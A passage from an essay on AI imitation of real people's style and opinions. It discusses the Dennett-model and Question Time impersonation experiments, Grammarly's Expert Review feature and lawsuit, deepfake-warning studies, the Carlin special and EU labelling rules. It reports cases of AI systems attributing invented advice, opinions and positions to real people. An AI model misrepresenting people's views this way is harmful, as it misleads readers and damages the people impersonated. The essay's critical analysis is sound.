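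A better experiment would show people an unlabelled imitation in an ordinary setting. Researchers could use the café paragraph, a little-known passage by Hemingway, and a paragraph on the same subject in no particular style. Some people would see one of these in a feed of Hemingway quotations, some in a student magazine, and others in a message from a friend. Later, the researchers would ask them what they remembered about the paragraph and who they thought had written it, without offering any names.

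The results would help settle the dispute between the false-attribution view and the view that a close imitation is itself a claim. If people credit Hemingway with anything they find in the Hemingway feed, including the plain paragraph, it is mostly the setting that misleads them. If many people credit him with the café paragraph in the student magazine but not with the plain one, the style is misleading them by itself. I suspect the setting would matter more for the café paragraph, and style would matter more in a message between relatives, where a familiar way of writing may be the main evidence of who sent it.

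Researchers would have to deceive people to find out, which is probably one reason the experiment is missing. But a university can approve deception, as Haverals and Martin's did when it let them swap the labels on Queneau. Families could agree to receive one fake message from a relative within the next six months, without knowing when. The warning would make them a little more suspicious than usual, so if the fake still fooled many of them, it would probably fool even more people who hadn't been warned.

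## Inventing opinions and advice for a real person

Suppose a student shows a model a short story she has written and asks it to redo the opening in Hemingway's style. Then she asks what Hemingway would have thought of her own version, and the model replies, "He would have told you to cut the first page." She knows that a model wrote both answers, so she isn't misled about who is speaking. But the second answer, unlike the first, makes a claim about Hemingway that could be false.

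The new opening may be a poor imitation, but only the remark about the first page makes a claim about Hemingway's opinions. "In the style of Hemingway" describes the form of the writing, while "Hemingway would say" is a factual claim about him, which can be false even if the reader knows it came from a machine. Searle's test of asking what would count as a mistake gives the same result. If Hemingway liked slow openings, the model is wrong about him, even if everyone understands that he isn't the one speaking.

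People who write "would say" aren't always making a claim about the real person. La Bruyère used "Montaigne would say" to introduce a pastiche, and his readers presumably expected an imitation rather than a fact about Montaigne. Some questions about what a person would say also have no clear answer. Hemingway told the Paris Review that he had rewritten the last page of *A Farewell to Arms* thirty-nine times, which is decent evidence of what he would tell a student who hates revising. But nothing he wrote settles what he would have thought of podcasts. A model that confidently gives his opinion of them may not be strictly wrong, but it misleads the student about how much anyone can know.

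### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

The builders of DigiDan, a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, tested whether readers could tell its invented opinions from his real ones. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, they chose a living philosopher over someone like Kant partly so they could ask Dennett what he thought of the answers.

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser describe the test in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without selecting the best ones. Then 425 people tried to pick Dennett's answer out of each set of five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly.

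The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants, who only had to pick out the human philosopher's answer, did little better than chance.

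An expert who chose the model's answer believed that Dennett had said something he never said. The experts knew his work well and knew that most of the answers they saw were fake, so a reader who sees a single answer under his name has much less protection against this mistake.

The scores don't measure how often the model got Dennett's views right, though. An answer that stated something Dennett really believed could fool an expert, but it might also be too clumsy to do so. Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's answers didn't match Dennett's views. Whenever two of its four answers to a question contradicted each other, at least one was wrong about him.

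GPT-3 is long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence about readers than about what models can do now. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how scholars use language models, still cites the experiment as evidence that experts can distinguish a philosopher from a model, but less reliably than expected.

### Better than the real panel

Steffen Herbold, who studies AI at the University of Passau, and three co-authors ran a larger test with people whose opinions matter to voters. For their 2026 paper, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, they took 520 answers by 112 panellists on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. The answers came from episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, answer the same questions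 while impersonating the same panellists.

The model received only the question, the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and instructions to reply in about 200 words in a conversational tone. It had no samples of how the panellist spoke.

In June 2024 the researchers recruited 948 adults, a representative sample of the British public, and told them only that the answers came from *Question Time*. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for authenticity, the paper's term for how likely it was that the named person had given it. The table gives the size of each difference, where 0 means no overall tendency and 1 means every difference favoured the same side.

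| Comparison | Seemed more authentic | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real and invented answers, seen separately | invented | 0.55 |
| Real and invented answers, side by side | invented | 0.28 |
| Real and invented answers, seen separately with a short biography | invented | 0.25 |
| Real answers under the right name and under a random panellist's name | right name | 0.39 |

The last row shows that participants weren't accepting everything, since they noticed when a real answer had the wrong person's name on it. But they found the model's invented answers more believable than what the panellists had said. They also found them more coherent and relevant, which is less surprising because the panellists were talking live on television and sometimes avoided the question.

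The model imitated the panellists' style poorly, yet participants rated its answers as authentic. It rarely used phrases like "I think", which the panellists used constantly, and it had a larger vocabulary and repeated more of the question's wording than they did. A name and a plausible opinion were enough to convince participants, with hardly any of the panellists' style. This is almost the reverse of the café paragraph, which has Hemingway's style and none of his opinions.

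Participants judged that about half of the invented answers differed in content from the real ones. The researchers examined 50 of those pairs and found 13 in which the model took a different position from the panellist, so they estimate that this happened in about 13% of all the invented answers. In another 14 pairs, only the model addressed the question. The researchers didn't count these as differences of position, but a politician who avoids a question usually does so on purpose, and a model that answers it for them commits them to something they were careful not to say. However, a panellist might have agreed with some of the invented positions on another night.

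The most worrying result is that ratings of how authentic an invented answer seemed had no notable relationship with how closely it matched what the person had said. So readers can't rely on feel to judge whether a model has got somebody's views right.

After rating the answers, over 85% of participants said that any use of AI in public debate should be made explicit and that people should know how the system was developed. Participants were divided about regulation. When the researchers then revealed which answers a model had written, more than 90% kept their opinions.

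### Advice from Stephen King for $12 a month

Companies can also sell invented opinions. In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a paid feature that put the names of real writers and scholars on advice from a language model.

The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the journalist Julia Angwin later filed against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, describes what users saw. A user who submitted a draft first saw a message that Grammarly was "finding experts to review your piece", then a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short summary of her career. Brief comments then appeared next to particular passages, under the expert's name. Those under Angwin's name included "Lead with personal stake" and "Sharpen the opening". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button inserted sample text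 into the draft. The names also had a checkmark beside them like the ones social networks give verified accounts, according to Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga* (2026).

The experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the technology journalist Kara Swisher and a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices. They also included Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. None appear to have given permission.

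In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton describes trying the feature in March 2026 after learning that he was one of the experts. He submitted a colleague's draft about a protest. A comment under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, suggested opening with "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". The stated reason was that Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* draws readers in with sensory detail. A comment under Swisher's name recommended adding a digression. Newton knows Swisher and thought this was nothing like her real advice, which is blunt and funny.

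In a published disclaimer, Grammarly said it named the experts only to inform users, and that this didn't imply "any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement" by them. Newton found the disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page on which Grammarly also promised "insights from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts". Alex Gay, a vice president at Superhuman, said the feature had never claimed the experts were directly involved, The Decoder reported.

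Gay had a point about the wording. "Applying ideas from" and "inspired by" do not mean "written by", and an attentive user of a $12-a-month service might have worked out that Stephen King was not reading their drafts. But a margin comment with a name on it normally comes from the person named. Even a user who understood from the disclaimer that Carreyrou had no connection with Grammarly could still believe that he would give this advice.

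Superhuman first offered to remove experts who emailed to opt out. Defector's *vindicated at last in my years long loathing of grammarly* points out that this was little use to people who didn't know they were included, since there was no public list. Sagan, who is dead, could not opt out. On March 11 Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, announced that the company was disabling the feature. In an apology that Bernoff reprints in *The inadequacy of Grammarly’s apology*, he said the company had received valid criticism from experts "concerned that the agent misrepresented their voices". PR Daily's *Grammarly CEO defends tool that cloned journalists in podcast interview* reports that later that month he defended the idea behind the feature in an interview with Nilay Patel, one of the journalists it had imitated.

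### The name and the advice

Angwin sued in a New York federal court on the day of the apology, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent. She makes four claims:

1. Superhuman violated the right of publicity in California's common law, which stops others from exploiting a person's identity for commercial gain.
2. It violated a California statute against using someone's name to sell products without permission.
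3. It violated a similar New York statute, which covers only living people.
4. It unjustly enriched itself at the experts' expense.

Mehrotra called the claims meritless and said the company would fight them. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* also reports the company as saying that it had withdrawn the feature before Angwin sued and that few people had used it. In June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed the case before Judge John Koeltl and showed no ruling.

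All four claims are about the use of names, but Angwin also complains that the company attributed words to her that she never said and advice that she never gave. She alleges that it analysed her published work to guess what she would tell users. She says she may disagree with the resulting advice, and that a user who followed it and got a bad grade might blame her.

Using a person's name without permission and inventing her opinions are separate wrongs. If Expert Review had predicted Angwin's advice perfectly, all four claims would stand, because the company still hadn't asked to use her name. If she had licensed her name and the tool had then generated advice that reporters save their main finding for the last paragraph, her consent would probably defeat the claims about her name, but users would still have a false belief about her, and she would look like a bad editor. The case may therefore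 end without any court deciding whether it is wrong to invent a person's opinions. A false endorsement claim like the one Waits brought could have come closer to that question, but Angwin didn't make one, though she alleges that users would think the experts were at least associated with the comments.

There is fairly good evidence that the advice misrepresented people. *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026), a reprint of Stevie Bonifield's account in The Verge, reports that the "source" links beside the suggestions were often broken or led to pages unrelated to editing. One person named protested, "You just made something up and put my name on it."

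The Carreyrou comment turned a feature of his style into an opinion. *Bad Blood* may well contain vivid scenes, but that doesn't establish that Carreyrou thinks a writer covering a protest should open with chalk dust. He might think so, or he might tell a reporter on deadline to start with the news. A model that has learned only how someone writes has learned little about what they would tell others, because people often write one way and advise another. A novelist famous for page-long sentences, for example, may teach her students to write shorter ones.

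Newton admits that ordinary chatbots do something similar. Anyone can ask one to edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would", and it will do so without his permission or any payment to him. He thinks Grammarly behaved worse, though not by as much as he would like, because it drew up a list of real people and sold subscriptions to advice invented in their names. Someone who types Newton's name into a chatbot also knows the result is a guess and can discount it, whereas Grammarly told users who hadn't asked for anyone in particular that its software had found the right expert.

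### Quotation marks

An invented quotation is the most harmful kind of invented opinion, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the person said exactly those words. If the model had written, "As Hemingway put it, 'The first page is where a writer clears his throat,'" the student would have reason to think that he had said it and that she could repeat it in an essay. The quotation was made up for this example, and as far as anyone knows Hemingway never said it, but it sounds plausible.

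A language model writes a quotation the same way it writes a pastiche, by adding likely words, so it can produce a sentence that sounds like Hemingway but that he never wrote. The user wants this in a pastiche, but in a quotation it is an error the user can't see, because the better the model has learned his style, the more genuine the quotation looks.

Quotations also spread more easily than other text. Readers would probably lose interest in a paragraph of speculation about Hemingway's views on openings before anyone repeated it without its hedges, but a single sentence with his name after it fits on a poster. Once that sentence has been copied widely enough, people will cite it as evidence of what he thought, and a later model may learn it as something he said. Thucydides at least warned his readers that he had worded the speeches in his history himself.

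### When it is reasonable to guess

Models can still reasonably say what a real person might think, as historians, biographers and teachers often do. A student who has read John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* will understand it better after working out what Mill would say about banning a particular newspaper, and a model that argues the case as Mill might can show her an objection she had missed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues similarly defend their Dennett model as a tool for thinking. Even an answer that Dennett would have rejected can give a philosopher a useful idea.

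The defence works only if there is a relevant record to draw on. Mill wrote at length about free speech, so a guess about the newspaper can rest on his writing, which the student can look up. For most of Grammarly's experts, the public record contained plenty of journalism or scholarship but perhaps nothing about how to edit a stranger's essay. When the record has nothing relevant, a model can still offer an argument without presenting it as the person's own. "Someone who values free speech as highly as Mill did might object that..." is nearly as useful and doesn't attribute the objection to Mill. The advice about chalk dust would have been no better or worse without Carreyrou's name. His name added authority, which Salvian also wanted from Timothy's.

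The guess also has to be recognizable as a guess. Putting "probably" in the sentence itself, with the reason for it, is much clearer than a general notice elsewhere because it shows which parts are evidence and which are conjecture. This matters because, in the results from *Question Time*, British adults found a model's conjectures more believable than the truth and could not reliably tell which were accurate.

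Anything in quotation marks should be something the person really said, except in satire and other open fiction, where everyone understands that the speech is invented. A satirist can write a ridiculous speech for a prime minister without marking any of it as a guess. Even satire depends on the record to some extent, because a caricature of someone's views is only funny if it exaggerates something they are known to think. If a satirist writes a believable speech for a politician on a subject the politician has never discussed, the speech exaggerates nothing and will misinform some of the audience.

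The student with the short story could have had an answer like this:

> Hemingway told the Paris Review that he rewrote the last page of *A Farewell to Arms* thirty-nine times, so he would probably have expected another draft. I don't know of anything he said about openings like yours. I would cut the first page, but that's my advice, not his.

If she cuts the page after reading that, she will do it because the advice seemed good to her, and she won't tell her class that Hemingway hated first pages.

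## Whether a label removes the deception

If Van Meegeren had signed *Supper at Emmaus* "Van Meegeren, after Vermeer", the painting would have been a pastiche. This suggests that any forgery becomes a pastiche once it has an honest label, meaning a notice telling the audience that the work is an imitation or that AI made it.

Under the definitions, a label removes the deception, but only for people who notice it and change their beliefs because of it. The label also has to stay with the work, which people may still be reading long after the imitator has lost track of it.

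### The secret diaries of Alan Clark

Alan Clark was a Conservative politician whose diaries, published in 1993, were still selling well four years later. In March 1997 the London Evening Standard began printing a weekly parody of them by the journalist Peter Bradshaw. The heading was "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", later changed to "Secret Political Diary", and a photograph of Clark appeared beside it. A sentence or two about him appeared underneath, followed by a statement that Bradshaw, whose name was in capitals, was imagining how Clark might have recorded the week's events.

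So every column named its real author above the text. Clark sued anyway, and in January 1998 he won.

In *Law report*, O'Hanlon (1998) writes that Mr Justice Lightman asked whether a substantial body of the Evening Standard's readers had been misled, or were likely to be, "more than momentarily and inconsequentially", and whether this had damaged Clark or was likely to. He heard from sensible people who had been fooled, and considered how closely people read the paper, especially the lines under a heading. He concluded that the paper had made the columns look too real, that they gave conflicting messages about who wrote them, and that Bradshaw's name didn't do enough to cancel the impression left by the heading.

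The Independent quotes the judge as saying it was no defence for the newspaper that its readers would have understood if they were "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent". This sets a lower standard for readers than *Pelham II*, where the question was whether someone familiar with the earlier work would recognise the pastiche.

Clark won on two grounds. One was *passing off*, the common-law wrong of presenting goods or work as someone else's and so harming that person's trade. The other was false attribution of authorship, under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A case digest, *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, explains that for passing off, it was enough that one reasonable reading of the column misled a substantial number of people, even if others read it correctly. For false attribution, however, the judge had to settle on a single meaning.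 He found that the column presented Clark as its author, although it also named Bradshaw.

This complicates the false-attribution view, which holds that an honest signature is enough to prevent deception. Proust's joke heading fooled nobody, but Flaubert was long dead. Clark was alive, wrote diaries, and was standing for Parliament, so he could plausibly have had a newspaper column.

The ruling still allowed plenty of parody, even parody that fooled readers for a moment. Bradshaw could go on writing the diaries as long as the paper made his authorship clear enough. The editor, Max Hastings, whose paper was by then facing a legal bill of about £250,000, promised a special edition headed "Not Alan Clark's Diary", with Clark's eyes blacked out in the photograph. This was a better label than the original.

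An AI notice in small type under a real person's name and photograph has the same weakness as Bradshaw's credit. Readers see the name and face first and may never read the notice.

### Believing the warning and the video

Even a label that everyone reads may not undo the effect of what follows. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. (Simon Clark is a psychologist at the University of Bristol, not the diarist.)

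In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by filming one actor and swapping in another's face. A control group saw the original video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

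Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes). The table gives the average ratings in the second experiment, which had 34 to 48 people in each group.

| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession obscured | none | −0.29 | 0.00 |
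| Deepfake | none | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | general | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real | none | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real | general | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real | specific | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Compared with the control group, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. Across the experiments, most people who received the specific warning still relied on the video, including people who said they believed the warning.

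The general warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, but it didn't persuade people that the deepfake was fake. It also made people less willing to believe the real video. A notice that "some content may be AI-generated" could have the same drawback, since it casts doubt on everything around it.

The third experiment used a different confession, in which a fictional vegan influencer admitted to eating a burger. British participants who read the specific warning and then watched a deepfake of the confession still gave an average rating of 1.04 when asked whether someone had seen her eating the burger. People who watched a real video without a warning gave 2.00. Many of the warned participants may have doubted the warning, since their average rating for whether the video was a deepfake was only 0.76.

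A reasonable objection to these results is that participants may have treated even a fake confession as a clue in the story, because John Carter doesn't exist and they knew only what the researchers showed them. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Participants who thought the evidence was worthless could choose the midpoint of the scale, but people in a study may feel that they are supposed to reach a verdict.

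A larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. In it, 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and all but the control group then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false" made people less inclined to blame him, but they still blamed him more than the control group did. This case was fictional too, so it doesn't answer the objection. However, Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a study with a similar result, in which fact-checks did not repair all the damage to politicians' reputations.

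### From video to prose

The evidence that people dismiss fake text more easily than fake video is weak. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes an experiment that presented 443 people with invented political scandals as deepfake video, synthetic audio or plain text. The videos gave some people false memories of the scandals, but they weren't consistently more effective than text.

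That experiment compared formats, not labels. Spearing and colleagues cite another that tested warnings on misleading AI-written text. Telling people that AI systems make mistakes didn't reduce the text's influence by itself, but combining that warning with a later correction eliminated the influence. So prose can also keep some of its influence after a general warning, and readers seem to need to hear specifically what is wrong.

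A label on a pastiche usually has an easier job than a warning on a deepfake, because it only has to tell readers who wrote the words. The specific warning had some success at the equivalent task. In all three experiments, people who read it before a deepfake leaned, on average, towards thinking the video was fake. It was less effective at stopping them from believing what the video showed. The café paragraph gives readers almost nothing to believe beyond its authorship, so once they know that Hemingway didn't write it, it hardly matters whether they believe the rest.

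The football chairman's letter is different, because a supporter who sees "joke" at the top will know that he didn't write it but may still think the manager's job is in danger. If the video results carry over to writing, labels should work well for borrowed style and less well for invented confessions, decisions and opinions. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments read a labelled pastiche, but it is a good reason to be more careful with what an imitation says about its target than with how it sounds.

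### "What you're about to hear is not George Carlin"

In January 2024 the comedy podcast Dudesy released an hour-long stand-up special in a cloned voice of George Carlin, the American comedian who died in 2008. The case is useful because the label was so plain. A voice calling itself a comedy AI opened the recording with "What you're about to hear is not George Carlin", and said it had listened to all his material and was doing an impersonation. The imitation Carlin then explained that he had been dead and apologised for taking so long to produce new material.

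Anyone who heard the first minute knew Carlin wasn't speaking. His daughter, Kelly Carlin, objected anyway. In Gizmodo's *A Robot George Carlin Standup Special is the Dumbest AI Stunt*, she said that dead people don't get a vote and that her father had hated people putting words in his mouth. She wanted the makers to take his name off the special, and said she wouldn't have cared if they had called it "Carlin-esque" or "in the style of".

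Her objection was therefore about consent, and about his name more than his style. The estate's lawsuit was similar. The *Complaint for Damages* (2024), filed by Carlin's executor and Main Sequence, Ltd., the company that held his rights, made two claims under California's publicity law and one for copyright infringement. None of these claims required anyone to have mistaken the voice for Carlin's.

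The complaint raised one harm that concerns what audiences believe, arguing that younger people who had never heard Carlin would form their idea of him from the special. Irvin found similar damage in Van Meegeren's forgeries, though the special carried no false name. The argument has some force, because even a labeled impersonation gives people an impression of the person, and newcomers can't tell which parts are wrong. But the same is true of an unflattering biography or a bad impressionist, so this harm can't show that the special was deceptive.

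The label may also have been wrong about who wrote the special. Chad Kultgen, one of the podcast's hosts, had described the show as "created by, controlled by and written by, to some degree", an AI, according to Fortune (2024). After the estate sued, a spokeswoman said that Kultgen had written the special himself and put the script through a voice generator, according to Smithsonian magazine's *George Carlin A.I. Imitation Case Reaches Settlement*. If so, listeners knew the voice wasn't Carlin's but were mistaken about who had written the jokes. Dutton would call that a misrepresented performance, and an unusual one, because a person's work was presented as a machine's.

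Kultgen and his co-host, Will Sasso, settled the case by agreeing to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

### How labels get lost

Carlin's imitator gave the disclaimer once, at the start of an hour-long special. Someone who clips two minutes from the middle cuts the disclaimer, even without meaning any harm. A clip with the joke about being dead would show that it's an imitation, but the special also covered gun control, and a clip of that part would sound like Carlin himself.

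Deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. BGR found that other channels had re-uploaded the special after the hosts took it down. According to the complaint, the hosts also deleted the podcast's earlier video imitating the American football player Tom Brady when he threatened to sue, and a third party put it back on YouTube.

Written text loses its label even more easily, because a person copying a paragraph selects only the words they want. Quoting is worse, because someone who repeats a good line usually credits whoever seems to have said it, so the label "in the style of Carlin" becomes "Carlin". Carlin was wrongly credited while he was alive, without AI being involved. In 1999 people began forwarding a sentimental essay called "The Paradox of Our Time in History" under his name, and he put a denial on the front page of his website. He thought that serious fans would notice the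 wrong tone of voice but that a casual fan "has no way of knowing". If a model got the tone right, serious fans would lose that clue too.

Hidden marks don't solve this for an ordinary reader, who can't see them. Readers can't rely on detection software either, which missed nearly all of the fine-tuned imitations in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

The best way to keep a label from being lost is to put it in the text that people will copy. La Bruyère wrote "Montaigne would say" into the passage itself, so an editor who dropped his explanatory note would still have to change the passage to remove the label.

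### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the systems' output, including text. It also requires *deployers*, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, to put visible or audible labels on some content. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media isn't a deployer, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

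Deployers must label *deepfakes*, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In guidelines published on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that the test is how the content would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children and elderly people if they are likely to see it, whether or not the deployer intends to deceive anyone. Deployers don't have to allow for strangers spreading it beyond that audience. A label at the beginning isn't enough if people may well miss the beginning, so the disclaimer on the Carlin special would probably need repeating.

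The rules are lighter for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Deployers must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The exception doesn't cover works whose nature might be unclear to their audience. One of the Commission's examples is AI-generated music that resembles the individual style of existing artists.

A separate, narrower rule requires deployers to label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. Even then, they don't need a label if a person has properly reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

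The visible labelling rules therefore mostly don't cover prose imitations of a real person. Such an imitation can't be a deepfake, because the definition leaves out text, and the Commission lists AI-generated fantasy novels among the texts that need no label. The café paragraph wouldn't need a label in a magazine, but an audiobook of it in a clone of Hemingway's voice probably would need one. An invented article about an election under a politician's name would normally need a label if nobody had reviewed it. But if a model had written the Alan Clark diaries, and the Evening Standard's editor had checked them and taken responsibility for them, Article 50 wouldn't have required any notice to readers.

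A label that satisfied Article 50 might not have helped Clark anyway. The Act requires deployers to disclose that AI made the content, but a politician can use AI to draft a real column. Readers who saw "AI-generated" under Clark's name and photograph could still have assumed that he had done so. They needed to know that he hadn't written or approved it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed other parts of the Act but not this date. It extended the deadline only for the machine-readable marks, to 2 December 2026, and only for systems already on the market before August. Deployers don't have to label older deepfakes, but they do have to label public-interest text that they generated earlier and published after the rules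 began. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

### When the joke is label enough

Many imitations need no label. An exaggerated line, like the one about the rain in the bad-Hemingway contest, is safer than a label because the joke is still there when someone copies the line.

Genre is less reliable, since it often depends on the surroundings. Spoof diaries were not new in 1997, but a substantial number of Evening Standard readers thought Bradshaw's was real. He was imitating a man who published diaries, in a newspaper where such a man might publish one, and writing about real, current events. Exaggeration also has to be obvious to people who don't know the target well. A fan may notice at once that a line is too pompous even for the politician being imitated, while other readers take it as a sign that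 the politician is pompous.

A rough test is to take the most believable paragraph of the imitation, put it under the target's name and photograph, and imagine a stranger reading it in a hurry. If the stranger would laugh or be puzzled, the imitation probably doesn't need a label. If they would believe it, and especially if they might then pay, vote or think worse of someone because of it, it needs a notice, as prominent as the name, saying that the person didn't write it.

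The chairman's letter fails this test, despite the sailing. It could have begun, "Dear Derek, This is a chatbot doing an impression of our chairman, and it regrets to inform you that we have hit the rock again." Martin would then have had to delete the first half of that sentence, as well as crop out his friend's message, to hide that a chatbot wrote the letter.

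## Honesty norms for models that imitate real people

A joke about being a chatbot, like the one in the chairman's letter, would be tiresome if a model put one in every imitation. It would also usually be pointless, since most people who ask for a page of Hemingway already know that he didn't write it. Developers, researchers and writers' organisations have published rules that cover parts of the problem. The seven norms in this section combine most of those rules with a few others that follow from the arguments and experiments.

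### Don't present the target as the author

A model shouldn't say that Hemingway wrote the café paragraph, or help anyone present it so that people think he did. This follows from the false-attribution view if a misleading setting counts as false attribution, as a false byline does. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits impersonating anyone, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit impersonation, along with fraud and spam.

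It takes very little to imply a false author. In *Help!—AI Is Stealing My Readers*, the jazz critic Ted Gioia describes a new jazz book whose author shared his uncommon surname. He would have expected to know of any other jazz writer with that name, and suspected a new kind of impersonation. The surname on the cover may be enough to sell such a book to Gioia's readers, even if the first name is different.

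A novel about the American Civil War might need a letter signed "A. Lincoln", with a date and a letterhead. Readers aren't meant to believe that signature, just as Proust's readers weren't meant to believe "by Gustave Flaubert". Google's rule applies only when there is an aim to deceive, and the company says it may make exceptions for art and education. So a model can write the letter for the novel, but should stop helping if the user wants to sell it to a collector.

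### Treat an open request as honest

Under the performance view and Anthropic's and OpenAI's honesty rules, a model isn't lying when it writes a paragraph in Hemingway's style at a user's request. It doesn't need to remind the user that Hemingway isn't the author.

When a user openly asks a model to imitate someone's style, the model doesn't deceive that user, but the imitation may still deceive whoever receives it. For example, a thief could ask for an email in a father's style and use it to trick the father's daughter into thinking he wrote it.

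### Think about who will read it next

The European Commission's guidelines on deepfakes use a test of how content would appear to its foreseeable audience. The same test suits prose, which the EU's labelling rules mostly don't cover.

People often publish text with less editing than one would expect. Kurkowski's *How Writers Can Protect Their Work From AI Exploitation* describes two romance authors whose finished books still contained a chatbot's remarks, including revision notes that mentioned other authors' styles. If the two authors had deleted the notes, readers would not have had this evidence of how the authors worked.

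Other models may also repeat false information they find about the person being imitated. AlgorithmWatch's *An AI slop farm stole my identity* reports that a Bulgarian content farm used the writer's identity, and that ChatGPT then told people who asked that the writer worked there.

A model can't track how people use its output, and if it had to prevent every misuse, it would have to label or refuse almost everything. It can fairly be expected to consider only what it can work out from the request and the conversation. A page in Hemingway's style for a homework exercise needs no label or clue. A realistic letter in which a living chairman sacks his manager would fool a stranger, so the model could put a clue in the text or ask what the letter is for. Google's and OpenAI's policies are addressed to users and don't cover how a model should write for strangers. Applying the Commission's question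 to ordinary prose is therefore an inference from its guidelines and from the evidence on labels.

### Keep manner apart from opinions and quotations

A model that imitates a person's writing style should label any guess about that person's opinions as a guess. Except in writing openly presented as fiction, it should use quotation marks only for the person's actual words.

The best evidence for this norm is the *Question Time* experiment, in which British adults found a model's invented answers more believable than the panellists' real ones. Invented advice can also embarrass the person it is attributed to. Julia Angwin says in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits Grammarly credited to her "were making the sentences worse, more complex".

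Bukingolts takes a stricter position in discussing a museum exhibit where visitors talk to an imitation of Salvador Dalí, arguing that only the person imitated has the authority to represent how they would respond to something new. But that would rule out much ordinary history teaching, and a guess seems honest enough if it is clearly marked as one.

A more serious objection is that style and content may not be separable. Wang and colleagues tested systems that write about a requested subject in a literary author's style. When they asked for a passage in the style of the American writer Hamlin Garland about a group of people surviving after being stranded, one system produced an unrelated conversation involving a Mrs. Lambert.

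The researchers' method tries to separate an author's style from the subject matter. They first train a model on plain restatements of the author's passages, which keep the events but drop the style. This shows them which parts of the model's internal activity mostly carry subject matter. They then suppress those parts while the model learns the author's style from the original passages. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the score for keeping to the requested subject from about 60 to 68 out of 100 and lowered a measure of overlap with the author's text from 47 to 27.

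So even researchers who work hard to separate style from content don't fully succeed, and a model asked only for an author's style may also reproduce some of her usual subjects. But the norm is about what readers end up believing, and a model can add "that's my guess, not something she said" no matter how thoroughly its training has mixed her sentences with her ideas.

### Don't oversell the likeness

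"This is exactly how Dickens would have written it" is a factual claim, and a model rarely has good grounds for it.

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained a fairly small model to imitate four novelists, with a separate version for each. A scoring program compared each story with a real passage by the novelist, and closer matches earned the model a higher reward. On the final scale, a score of 1 means the story and the passage are roughly as similar as two well-matched passages by the same person. The trained model's stories averaged 0.98 for Jane Austen and 0.81 for Dickens, while the best of the larger models without this training scored 0.52 and 0.37.

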